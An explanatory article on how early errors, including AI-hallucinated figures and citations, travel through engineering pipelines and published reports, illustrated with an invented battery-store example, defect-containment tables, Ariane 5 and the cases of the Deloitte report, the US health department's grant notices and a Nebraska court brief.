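# Tracing how early AI errors spread through engineering and decision pipelines

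## What an early error is and how it spreads

Large engineering projects, and many business and government decisions, pass through a pipeline, a series of stages that each build on the output of earlier ones. One team writes down what a system must do. Engineers calculate and design from that document, buyers order parts from the design, testers check the parts, and managers read the test reports and decide whether to go ahead. An artifact is anything a stage produces and passes on, such as a requirement, calculation, design, test or report. An early error is a wrong statement in one of the first artifacts. People and programs further along build on it, often without knowing it.

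A requirement states what a system must or must not do, and designers and testers both work from it. An assumption is an unconfirmed statement that an artifact relies on. A single sentence can easily mix the two. In "the cooling shall keep the cells below 55 °C in outside air of up to 40 °C", the 55 °C limit is a requirement, but the 40 °C figure may be only someone's belief about the weather. The checklists in NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* include writing down the assumptions behind a requirement and confirming them before baselining. A baseline is an agreed set of requirements, designs or documents that can afterwards change only through formal approval, so an unconfirmed assumption is harder to remove once it is part of one.

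### Where AI works in these pipelines

A large language model is an AI system that is trained on very large amounts of text and writes text or code in response to a request. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading their results.

*Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, run between November 2024 and March 2025, of people who work with requirements. More respondents had used generative AI to write specifications (66%) than to validate them (39%). They worried most about hallucination, meaning invented content that reads like fact, and over-reliance on AI. Only 57 people finished the questionnaire, most respondents were European, and the answers are now well over a year old.

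AI is now also used in the stages before and after that document. *Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation* (2026) describes a platform that turns discussions among a system's future users and owners into structured requirements. Later in the process, the software company JuliaHub gave an agent high-level requirements for an electric forklift, as described in *Can an AI Agent Design and Verify a Real Engineering System?* (2026). The agent had to split them into requirements for each subsystem, build models, and verify the finished design against the original list, while supervising a team of other agents. JuliaHub has said it will present the results at a webinar on 16 December 2026. *Octave advances AI workflows with engineering partners* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the engineering contractors Fluor and MAIRE are developing AI tools for planning, for compliance checks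 on piping and instrument diagrams, and for design reviews.

Nuclear licensing is a good public example because AI is used on both sides of it. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that it and several partners had used AI to convert a reactor safety analysis into licensing documents for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator. FedScoop reported that the 208-page draft took one day, while a team of people usually needs four to six weeks. The regulator also uses AI to shorten its own reviews, one of its officials says in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026). *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) lists a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies among the energy department's next steps.

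In the trial, the AI tool produced a list of gaps and missing information along with the draft, ExecutiveGov reported. A model can also fill a gap with something plausible and continue, which Onagh and Nayebi (2026) call "assumption injection" in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*. A filled gap is harder for a reader to notice than a listed one because it looks like every other line in the document.

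### An invented example: the battery store

The following example is invented, and it leaves out safety margins to keep the arithmetic simple. A company wants to build a battery store, a building full of battery cells that charge when electricity is cheap and discharge when it is expensive. An AI assistant drafts the requirements. In one line, it writes that the outside air at the site never exceeds 40 °C and adds a citation, which nobody opens. The true maximum is 47 °C.

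The cells produce 15 kW of heat and must stay below 55 °C. To size the cooling, an engineer uses a standard formula:

heat removed = UA × (cell temperature − air temperature)

UA is the cooler's capacity to pass heat, in kilowatts per degree of temperature difference between the cells and the outside air. With the cells at their limit of 55 °C and the air at 40 °C, the difference is 15 degrees. The engineer correctly calculates that removing 15 kW across 15 degrees takes a UA of 1 kW per degree, and writes that down.

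On a 47 °C afternoon, cells at their temperature limit are only 8 degrees hotter than the air, so the cooler removes only 8 of the 15 kW they produce. The other 7 kW heats them further. If they keep producing 15 kW, they settle at 62 °C, where they are 15 degrees hotter than the air and the cooler removes all the heat.

By then the figure of 40 °C has been through six artifacts:

| Artifact | What it contains | What it would contain with 47 °C |
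|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Outside air never exceeds 40 °C | Outside air can reach 47 °C |
| Heat calculation | UA = 15 ÷ (55 − 40) = 1 kW per degree | UA = 15 ÷ (55 − 47) = 1.875 kW per degree |
| Cooler order | One cooler, 1 kW per degree | One cooler, 1.875 kW per degree |
| Alarm threshold | Alarm at 45 °C outside, five degrees above the site maximum | Alarm at 52 °C outside |
| Test plan | Air at 40 °C, cells at 55 °C, pass at 15 kW | Air at 47 °C, cells at 55 °C, pass at 15 kW |
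| Investment decision | Site maximum 40 °C, cooling test passed, build | Cooling 7 kW short, do not build yet |

### How the error spreads

The simplest way an error spreads is by copying. The test plan and the investment paper both repeat the "40 °C" maximum from the requirements. Copies are fairly easy to find, because anyone who learns the true figure can search for the old one. But a manager who sees the same maximum in three documents may take them as three separate confirmations, when all three figures come from one line that nobody checked.

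An error also spreads when someone derives another number from it. The cooler order contains no temperature, only "1 kW per degree", so a search for "40 °C" won't find it. The calculation also changes the size of the error. The assistant was wrong by 7 degrees, but the site needs a cooler with almost twice the capacity of the one on order, because the formula divides by the gap between cell limit and air temperature, which has shrunk from 15 degrees to 8. If the true maximum had been 50 °C, the site would have needed 3 kW per degree, and at 54 °C it would have needed 15. So nobody can judge how much a wrong input matters from the input alone. The alarm threshold is also a derived number, and it causes separate harm because the alarm sounds only when the outside air reaches 45 °C. By then, cells at full output are already heating towards 60 °C.

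The most troublesome case is an error that becomes the standard for checking later work. The test engineer correctly takes the test conditions from the requirements, with the air at 40 °C, the cells at 55 °C and a pass mark of 15 kW. The cooler removes 1 × 15 = 15 kW and passes. The cooler and the measurement are both sound, but the cooler's design and the requirement are based on the same 40 °C, so they would agree whatever the weather at the site. Better thermometers or ten repetitions would give the same pass. A wrong standard can even count against correct work. An engineer who knew about the 47 °C and ordered the larger cooler would have to explain to a reviewer why it has nearly twice the required capacity.

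Software has the same problem, and in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment participants' programs passed the participants' own tests before hidden tests exposed the failures.

In NASA's glossary, verification answers the question "Did I build the product right?", and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" The cooler passes verification. Whether validation catches the mistake depends on what the validators compare the cooler with. NASA has them check the product against the recorded expectations of its users, and if that record includes the 40 °C figure, the cooler passes again. To catch the mistake, they would then need to compare the figure with something the pipeline did not produce, such as the site's own temperature records.

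### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of how far a system deserves the trust people place in it, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. In the battery store, the fault is whatever led the assistant to write 40 °C, perhaps a table for the wrong weather station. The error is the false figure and everything people have calculated from it, and it is latent until somebody notices it. The failure comes on the hot afternoon when the cells pass 55 °C.

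In their account, an error inside one component is "successively transformed into other errors" until it reaches the point where that component serves another. The first component then fails, and its failure is an external fault for the next one. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, names the links in this chain: activation leads from fault to error, propagation from error to failure, and causation from failure to the next fault. The chain can repeat at every hand-over in a pipeline. Delivering a wrong requirement is a failure of the drafting stage, and the same requirement is a fault for the heat calculation. Two people can therefore correctly give the same line of text different names if they draw the boundary of the system in different places.

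Many errors never lead to a failure. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons, and both apply to the battery store. The system may never use the faulty part of its state, as in a run of cool summers. Or it may have spare capacity that nobody planned as protection. If the supplier's nearest size were 2 kW per degree, the cooler would remove 16 kW at 47 °C and the wrong requirement would do no damage. But the error would remain in the document for the next project that reused it.

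The same definitions apply to the test that passed. A system fails when it departs from its purpose, which its specification does not always describe. If a product meets its specification but its users still cannot accept it, the specification had a fault. The paper's examples of such faults include "unwarranted assumptions".

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply this vocabulary to AI agents and point out where it fits poorly. An ordinary integrity check confirms that a stored item is intact, but an intact item in an agent's memory can still be wrong, because its correctness depends on what it means and where it came from. An incorrect "40 °C" would pass every check for corrupted data. They also describe how such an error spreads. A retrieved statement introduces a false assumption, the agent keeps it in memory, and another agent reuses it. An action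 based on the assumption then changes an external system, and restoring the agent's memory cannot undo that change.

### A timeline for one error

To find such errors, or to say how long one went unnoticed, we need names for the stages of an error. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, provides most of these names. It uses records called runs, each covering all the steps that one agent or team of agents took on one task. In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a repository, which is a folder whose changes are tracked by the program Git.

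| Step | What happened | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent carried on as if it had worked | Origin |
| 6 | The agent committed fully to the wrong folder | Lock-in |
| 23 | Git reported that the folder was not a repository | First visible sign |

The origin of a failure is the earliest step that introduces the error leading to it. It can be earlier than the step a reader would pick as the decisive mistake. When Wang and colleagues placed an origin before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive, it was usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the later step acted on it. Someone investigating the battery store might likewise blame the cooler order, because a bigger cooler would have saved the project, and leave the faulty requirement uncorrected.

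Lock-in is the step after which nobody saw the run recover, though Zhao and colleagues say they do not know that recovery is impossible. An engineering project has no exact counterpart, since the owner of the battery store can always buy another cooler, but the fix costs more at each stage.

The first visible sign is the step at which something outside the model's own reasoning first shows that an error exists. It may come before lock-in, while there is still time to act on it, or long after, as in the website run. The sign can appear without anyone detecting the error. In the battery store, the first sign comes when the air passes 40 °C and the temperature readings for cells at full output climb past 55 °C. If nobody is watching those readings, the error stays undetected at least until the alarm sounds at 45 °C.

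Travel distance is the number of stages or steps between an error's origin and its detection. In the website run it is at least 21 steps. In the battery store it is zero if a colleague opens the citation while the requirements are still in draft, one if the engineer doing the heat calculation looks up the local weather, and six if nobody finds the error until the store is running. The count depends slightly on how a team divides its work, because the alarm threshold and the cooler order could equally be treated as parallel branches or successive stages. Distances from two projects are comparable only if both divided the work in roughly the same way.

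## Measuring how far errors travel in an engineering project

A team can learn little about how well it catches errors in general from how far a single error traveled. It needs the distances of all the errors it has found, in a table of where people made each error against where they found it.

### Building the table

The table below is based on an error log that lists the stage that introduced each error and the stage in which it was found. The project is invented and has five stages and 120 logged errors. During integration, engineers join separately built parts and test them as one system.

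| Error made in | Found in requirements | Found in design | Found in coding | Found at integration | Found in service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 10 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 40 |
| Design | – | 15 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| Coding | – | – | 35 | 12 | 3 | 50 |

Containment is the share of errors made in a stage that people find in that same stage. Reviewers of the requirements found 10 of the 40 errors made in that stage, so its containment is 25%. Containment is 50% for design and 70% for coding.

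To get the mean travel distance of the requirements errors, multiply each number in the row by the stages those errors travelled, add up the results and divide by the total:

(10 × 0 + 6 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 12 × 3 + 8 × 4) ÷ 40 = 82 ÷ 40 = 2.05 stages

Design errors travel 0.9 stages on average and coding errors 0.36. Comparing requirements errors with these averages would be unfair to whoever wrote the requirements, because a requirements error in this project can travel up to four stages and a coding error at most two. It would be fairer to compare them with the requirements errors from the team's previous project.

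The mean of 2.05 also hides how widely the requirements errors were spread. Only 4 of the 40 travelled exactly two stages, while 16 got no further than design and 20 reached integration or service. A team that reports only the mean leaves out the most useful fact in the table, that design and coding stop few of the errors that get past the requirements review.

Both figures get worse after delivery because the log contains only the errors found so far. If ten more requirements errors turn up in the second year of service, containment drops to 10 of 50, or 20%, and the mean distance rises to 2.44 stages, even though the quality of the work hasn't changed. A newly delivered project will therefore look better than one that has been in service for years.

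Measured containment also depends on the rules for logging defects. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) uses logs in which a typing mistake counts as a defect if a review catches it, but not if the programmer notices it while still writing. A team that logged both kinds of mistake would report higher containment for the same work.

### Where the 70% and 80% figures come from

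The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the US Department of Defense, has published such figures for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. Feiler, Goodenough and colleagues (2013) report in *Four Pillars for Improving the Quality of Safety-Critical Software-Reliant Systems* that about 70% of errors enter early, half in the requirements and half in the architecture, the choice of a system's main parts and how they connect. Projects discover 80% of all errors only at system integration or later. Correcting an error in a later stage can take as much as 300 to 1,000 times the effort of correcting it in the stage where it arose.

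These percentages are not enough to fill in a table like the one above, which requires knowing both where each error began and where it was found. Suppose that 35% of errors begin in the requirements and that a project finds 20% of all errors before integration. If those early errors are all coding errors, containment for requirements is zero. If they are all requirements errors caught by the requirements review, containment is 20 ÷ 35, or 57%.

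The 80% figure also changes meaning between sources and within one. Feiler and colleagues apply it to requirements and architecture defects on their opening page, and to all errors three pages later. In slides for *A Four Pillar Improvement Strategy to Qualification of Embedded Software Systems*, Feiler (2018) uses it for the share of faults that projects discover after unit testing, which tests individual pieces of a program.

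The 2013 paper cites four older works for the 70% figure: Barry Boehm's book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), a 2002 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a 2003 study by Dabney and a 2004 book on software quality by Galin. The sentence with the range of 300 to 1,000 has no citation of its own. *System Architecture Virtual Integration* (Feiler, Wrage and Hansson, 2010) had already given the same 70% and 80% figures, with a repair cost of "16x or higher", and cited Boehm, NIST and Galin.

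One of those sources, NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), is weaker support than it looks. Its general table of where errors begin and where people find them has the word "example" in its title, as do two of its three general tables of repair costs. The report also has real data from surveys of software developers in two industries, but Feiler and colleagues cite the report as a whole, without pointing to specific tables. NIST's announcement of the study put the share of errors found "downstream" or after sale at "over half", well short of 80%.

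The 2010 paper also has a table of what it costs to remove errors, in which requirements errors account for 79% of the total. The table is a model based on published case studies and assumptions about the number of defects in a system of a given size. The paper uses it to estimate the savings from a method it proposes, and the aerospace programme behind that method paid for the institute's part of the work. The figures may still be right, but they are estimates drawn from older sources, so a team should not use them as a benchmark for its own table.

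### What is wrong with the requirements

Feiler and colleagues also cite a NASA study that sorted requirements errors by type:

| Type of requirements error | Share |
|---|---|
| Missing | 33% |
| Incorrect | 24% |
| Incomplete | 21% |
| Ambiguous | 6% |
| Overspecified | 6% |
| Inconsistent | 5% |

Missing and incomplete requirements together make up 54% of the faults in Jane Hayes's *Building a Requirement Fault Taxonomy* (2003). The study took fault types from earlier papers and revised them after examining NASA's own faults, ending with 13 categories. The borders between categories are partly a matter of judgement, and another analyst might count some of the incomplete requirements as missing. A reviewer can find incorrect requirements by checking every line of a document against its source, but a missing requirement has no line to check. To find it, the reviewer needs something outside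 the document, such as a list of the situations the system will face.

The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, later sponsored research at Boeing into why such errors get through. In *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016) examined eight real cases and questioned ten Boeing experts, each with more than 20 years in aviation. They identified four root causes: incomplete, incorrect or missing requirements; engineers implementing correct requirements incorrectly; inadequate analysis of what a change would affect; and poor planning. Eight cases and experts from a single company are not enough to rank these causes, and the research gives no rates to compare with NASA's.

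It does help to explain why errors may spread further in newer aircraft. When each system had its own equipment, a component failure rarely affected more than one or two systems. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers and networks, so one failure can affect many systems at once, and effects that are acceptable alone may not be acceptable together. DeSalvo and Fogarty also recommended examining the assumption that the requirements handed to suppliers are correct and complete.

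### Whether late fixes cost more

Projects may find many errors late, and a late fix may take far more effort than an early one, but either claim could be true without the other. The table of origin against detection can test only the first claim. Testing the second requires a record of the effort that went into each fix.

Menzies and colleagues did so with data from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014, drawn from a database of 47,376 logged defects. Two of the four authors worked at the Software Engineering Institute, the same organisation that published the figure of 300 to 1,000. Developers had logged their working time to the minute, and the researchers divided the time spent on each checking or testing task by the number of defects it removed. The result includes the work of finding a defect, repairing it and confirming the repair. For errors made in the requirements, the times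 were:

| Where the team removed the error | Median, minutes | 90th percentile, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

Half of the fixes took less than the median, and nine in ten took less than the 90th percentile. No increase in the table is close to hundredfold.

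The researchers counted two stages as different only if a resampling test found a difference at 99% confidence and the effect size was not small. By that standard, the stages did not differ for requirements errors. The only exception in all the data was a threefold rise for errors made in planning and fixed in unit test. They concluded that the projects "held no trace" of the effect.

"No trace" is a little strong, because the median fix time at integration is two and a half times the median in requirements review. Fix times in the later tests also vary so much that a real doubling could go unnoticed. The data are good evidence against a rise of 100 or 1,000 times in projects like these, but they do little to rule out a rise of two or three times.

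*Time-to-fix when mistake discovered in a later project phase* (Derek Jones, Shape of Code, 2020) offers similar evidence from 7,503 fixes in one large, safety-critical avionics project. The number of phases between mistake and fix explained 6% of the variation in fix time. Adding the identity of the person who made the fix raised that to 14%. Most of the mistakes were small, though, and 72% of the fixes took less than ten minutes.

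Menzies and colleagues also traced the belief in steeply rising costs and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related works. Boehm's curve combines data from large 1970s systems at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, and the individual data points are not available for checking. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine studies supporting the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data. Several of the others were made-up examples, and the one with a thousandfold rise gave no data.

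Engineers from Toshiba and IBM, however, told a workshop that fixing a defect after delivery of a large project cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, as fixing it early, although they did not supply the raw numbers. By contrast, NASA's Johnson Space Center reported that some types of non-critical defect took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early and 1.5 hours to fix late.

The paper offers five untested explanations for the missing effect. The effect may be a relic of the days when programmers used punch cards. It may appear in some projects but not others, or only in very large systems. Modern working methods may have reduced it by encouraging teams to revise earlier work, or modern tools may have reduced it by making large software changes easier.

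The third of these, project size, is also the main limit on the study. The median project lasted 61 days and had six people and about 4,200 lines of code. All the projects used the same development method, the Software Engineering Institute's Team Software Process, which includes systematic reviews. The data stop at delivery and do not cover replacing anything physical, such as the undersized cooler in the battery store. The analysis also does not separate serious defects from trivial ones. Even by the paper's own account, early decisions about the basic design of something like an aircraft carrier may still be too expensive to change.

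These projects also show that not every project finds 80% of its defects at integration or later, since their teams found and fixed 44% before coding began. How late errors surface depends at least partly on how much checking a team does early on.

The dispute matters when a team decides how much time to put into early checks. Suppose that a fix in the requirements stage takes one hour, and that a stricter review would catch ten of the 20 requirements errors that now reach integration or service in the invented project. The review saves 15 hours of repair if a late fix takes two and a half hours, and 2,990 hours if it takes 300. Judged by repair effort alone, a review that takes 100 hours is worthwhile only in the second case. This calculation leaves out the damage an error can do if nobody fixes it in time.

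### Ariane 5: from assumption to failure

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the flight sequence started, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) is a detailed public record of the decisions that led to the explosion.

The failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4. One part aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for a while after lift-off. The requirement to keep it running was more than ten years old. It allowed the launch crew of an earlier Ariane to stop a countdown in its last seconds and restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did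 not need this feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it into a whole number. The conversion would fail if the value was too large for the number format. Engineers had found seven variables with this risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was wrong for the horizontal value because Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three variables against a trajectory. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

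The supplier tested the unit thoroughly, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required, but never with the new rocket's countdown and trajectory, mainly because the specification left them out. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the problem.

A later simulation of the whole flight could also have revealed the error. The project originally planned to include the real units, but decided in 1992 to use software stand-ins. The Board accepted the technical arguments for this, but saw a definite risk in assuming that the unit's own tests or its record on Ariane 4 had already validated it. Reviewers, including external experts, did not notice this gap in the tests. The reasoning about the three variables was hard for outsiders to find among so many documents, and the Board found no direct reference to a justification in the program code.

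The conversion failed in flight, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required for any such error. That rule made sense for random hardware faults, because a second unit could take over. But the second unit ran identical software and shut down at almost the same moment.

The error travelled four stages if it began with the decision to leave the trajectory out of the requirements, and if the stages are requirements, software design, unit testing, system simulation and flight. Its origin is open to argument because the unprotected conversion had worked well on Ariane 4 and became dangerous only on a rocket with a different trajectory. The trajectory would count as a missing requirement in NASA's categories. Protecting one more variable would probably have been a small job, since the engineers had already protected four. Even if the fix had taken no longer just before launch than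 years earlier, finding the error only in flight would still have meant losing the rocket.

### What may differ when AI writes the documents

These figures describe work by people, and the most recent of the 171 projects dates from 2014. The table's arithmetic works for any pipeline, and the price of a cooler or a rocket does not depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the requirement. Other parts of this baseline are less certain to apply to AI work.

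The boundaries between stages may be harder to draw when an agent can write requirements, a design and tests in a single run. In the older projects, different people often handled successive stages, and a hand-over gave somebody a reason to read the document. If a team logs an agent's run as one stage, an error in the requirements that is found at the end of the run counts as contained, although the design and tests already depend on it. Counting each artifact as its own stage avoids this.

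The mix of errors may shift as well. A person who does not know the maximum temperature may leave it out, while a model may fill the gap with a plausible number, making the requirement incorrect instead of missing. NASA's 33% and 24% would then be a poor guide to what reviewers should look for.

AI could make fix times shorter or longer. Menzies and colleagues measured the total time to find an error, repair it and confirm the repair. AI may make the repair much faster, including rewriting every document that depends on the wrong line, but people still have to confirm that the new versions are right. If easier drafting also means that more documents depend on each requirement, people will have more to confirm.

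The log may become less reliable when AI writes part of the design. Menzies and colleagues had to assume that developers, who were usually logging their own team's work, correctly reported the stage in which each error arose. An engineer who finds a wrong figure in an AI-written design may not know whether the model made it up at that stage or took it from the requirements. Without a record of the model's steps, the engineer has to guess which stage to log.

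## How far AI errors travelled in published reports and decisions

Engineering teams rarely publish their error logs, so most of the AI errors that outsiders can trace are in public documents such as consultants' reports, government policies and lawyers' briefs. Letters, court filings and correction notices provide dates and often enough detail to work out where an error entered, who let it through and what people had done before anyone noticed.

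### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for people on income support. According to the department's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025), one question for the review was whether the rules in the system's code could be traced back to law and policy. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025, and the department published it on 14 August.

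Eight days later a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had noticed. A deputy secretary forwarded it to Deloitte that afternoon (Rishniw, 2025, *Urgent response requested*). The list included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. The report cited one of them on five pages. The list also included a real article by Terry Carney, cited under the wrong title. Deloitte had used it to justify design principles such as modularity, but according to the journalist it argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The department received a second query on 27 August, about the court cases that the report cited (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025).

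Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September. It wrote that its staff had finished the review before using generative AI to shorten the summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They checked the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The letter does not give the number of errors corrected or missed, so nobody outside the firm can calculate containment. If the explanation is right, the errors entered after the findings were complete, so the findings could not depend on them. The errors would then have travelled three stages, from formatting through Deloitte's checks and the department's acceptance to publication.

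That explanation accounts well for a wrong title, but it is less clear how formatting produced a book that nobody wrote, since Deloitte had given the tool its complete source list. Burton Crawford has published blog posts with similar titles, so the model may have turned a real post into a nonexistent book. The book may also have been in the source list already, which would mean it was there while people were still writing the argument. Comparing the drafts from before and after the formatting would show which happened.

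It is also unclear whether staff properly reviewed the AI output. The September letter describes a check in line with company policy, but six weeks later Deloitte (2025) accepted, in an apology from its chief executive, that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. She also objected that Deloitte had never told her department that AI caused the errors, although its letter to the Department of Finance implied that it had. The Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* put the refund at less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract.

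On 26 September, after a review under its own chief risk officer, Deloitte delivered corrected versions with changed footnotes and reference lists, a revised summary of the court case and edits for clarity. Malay Mail (2025) quoted the firm as saying that there were "no changes to the recommendations", and the corrected companion document, Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), contains a similar assurance. This may well be true, because recommendations about an IT system can rest on an analysis of its code, which a false legal reference would not affect. But Deloitte's letter about the corrections does not describe anyone checking what else supported the sentences with false sources.

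The correction notices could also mislead a reader. The report's web page, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), described the update as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", which leaves out the court case. Deloitte also added an AI disclosure to the report's methodology, but it describes a tool that the department had approved for analysing code, whereas the errors came from the publishing jobs. Someone reading only the disclosure would probably blame the wrong use of AI.

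The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, 130 days after the first correction, and did not explain in its notice what had changed. The department had started work on the report's urgent recommendations long before then.

### The US health department's funding notices

The US Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program pays for local projects, and Congress reserves three quarters of the grant money for repeating programmes proven effective by rigorous evaluation. On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services released two notices with the rules for the next round of grants. They required every project to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how the body works when healthy. The notices resemble a requirements document because applicants had to design their projects around them.

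Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up the seven articles that the notices cited on body literacy and could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be made up, and three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. The real articles gave the department little support. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that one was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, while the notices cited it on adolescents' decisions about sex.

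In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper of the US District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the cited studies appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He was expressing a suspicion about AI in a preliminary ruling, and he made no finding about how the citations came to be there. Some of the coverage was firmer. The full headline of Vohnoutka (2026), *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*, includes the claim that the judge "finds" the department used fake sources.

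The policy probably did not depend on these citations. The department had already tried to impose several of the same rules in July 2025, in a notice that another judge struck down that October. The requirement to teach body literacy was new, but the department acknowledged in the 2026 notices that there was a "near absence" of standards for it. The citations look more like support for a decision already made than the evidence behind it. Cooper would probably have ruled the same way without them. He objected to vague terms, requirements that contradicted the evidence and a change of policy that the department had not acknowledged, and he discussed the citations in one passage of a 61-page ruling.

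Talmor's findings reached the court with a motion on 15 July, 22 days after the notices came out and eight days before applications closed. On 19 August Cooper barred the department from applying the policy while the case continued. By then applicants had written their proposals, but the department had not chosen winners.

The ruling did not restore the grants the department had already cancelled. South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026) reports that the department cancelled 53 of 67 existing grants, and Common Dreams puts the value of those cancelled at about $67 million. Cooper was unsure whether his court had the power to reinstate them. King County, one of the plaintiffs, told the court that three years of data collection would be largely wasted without the money. The department cancelled these grants because they did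 not fit its priorities, so the losses should not be counted as damage from false citations. The filings listed by Georgetown Law (2026) show that the two sides were still arguing in mid-September over whether the department must hold the funds.

### A court brief in Nebraska

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two court cases that do not exist. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted she had not checked enough and could not explain where the cases came from, but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations came from, so AI may have played a part despite the lawyer's denial.

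People misattributed sources long before chatbots existed. Crosscheck's article about the health department credits a sentence on the grant programme to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Cooper's opinion attributes the same sentence to a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a different appeals court. A tired writer or a model could make such an error, and the published text would look the same.

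### Who caught the errors and what changed

| | Deloitte report | Health department notices | Nebraska brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | Nonexistent publications, a real article under a wrong title, errors in a court-case summary | Five of seven citations on body literacy | Two nonexistent court cases |
| Where it entered | Formatting and summarising before delivery, according to Deloitte | Unknown | Unknown |
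| Role of AI | Deloitte confirmed it | The judge suspected it | The lawyer denied it, and the court did not settle it |
| What it got past | Deloitte's review and the department's acceptance | The department's release of the notices | The lawyer's own checking |
| What people did next | The department began urgent actions from the report | Applicants wrote proposals to fit the notices | The court took the arguments out of the brief |
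| Who caught it | A welfare academic, through a newspaper | A lawyer for the plaintiffs | First finder not named |
| Time from release to challenge | 8 days | 22 days | Before the ruling |
| What changed | Footnotes, case summary and part of the fee; recommendations stayed | Policy on hold; cancelled grants stayed cancelled | Citations and arguments struck out |
| Who re-examined the conclusion | Deloitte | The court, mostly on other grounds | The court dropped the arguments |

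The Australian academic and the American lawyer each found the false sources from outside the organisation that had written the document, without inside information or special tools. The academic knew the field well enough to be surprised by an unfamiliar title, and the lawyer was looking for weaknesses. Someone at Deloitte or the health department could have run the same searches before publication, probably in an afternoon.

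The health department faced more outside pressure than Deloitte to reconsider its conclusions. A newspaper could embarrass Deloitte into fixing its references, but could not make the firm justify its recommendations again. The department had to defend its policy before a judge. When its lawyer suggested at the hearing that not all teaching had to cover body literacy, Cooper refused to accept an explanation that was not in the department's own documents.

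Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, reported on 12 June that a report about AI by the accounting firm KPMG was full of AI hallucinations. The article also included GPTZero's warning that citation hallucinations are rising. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it has an interest in the subject. Two days later, Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, listed five cases in which AI hallucinations had embarrassed governments, including South Africa's.

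### Counting false citations in court filings

Courts are a good place to look for false citations because judges and opposing lawyers have a reason to check the sources. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported in June that the lawyers and self-represented litigants who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots. Totals of such filings are harder to interpret because each depends on what its compilers count.

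The firm Axis Intelligence tracks AI failures, including court cases. Its dataset of 4 December 2026 had 48 incidents, although the page's navigation menu listed 47. The firm screens documents with a text-matching rule and then with an AI check that must produce an exact quotation from the document. Editors can also add entries by hand. The firm excludes judgments in which a court found false citations but did not establish where they came from.

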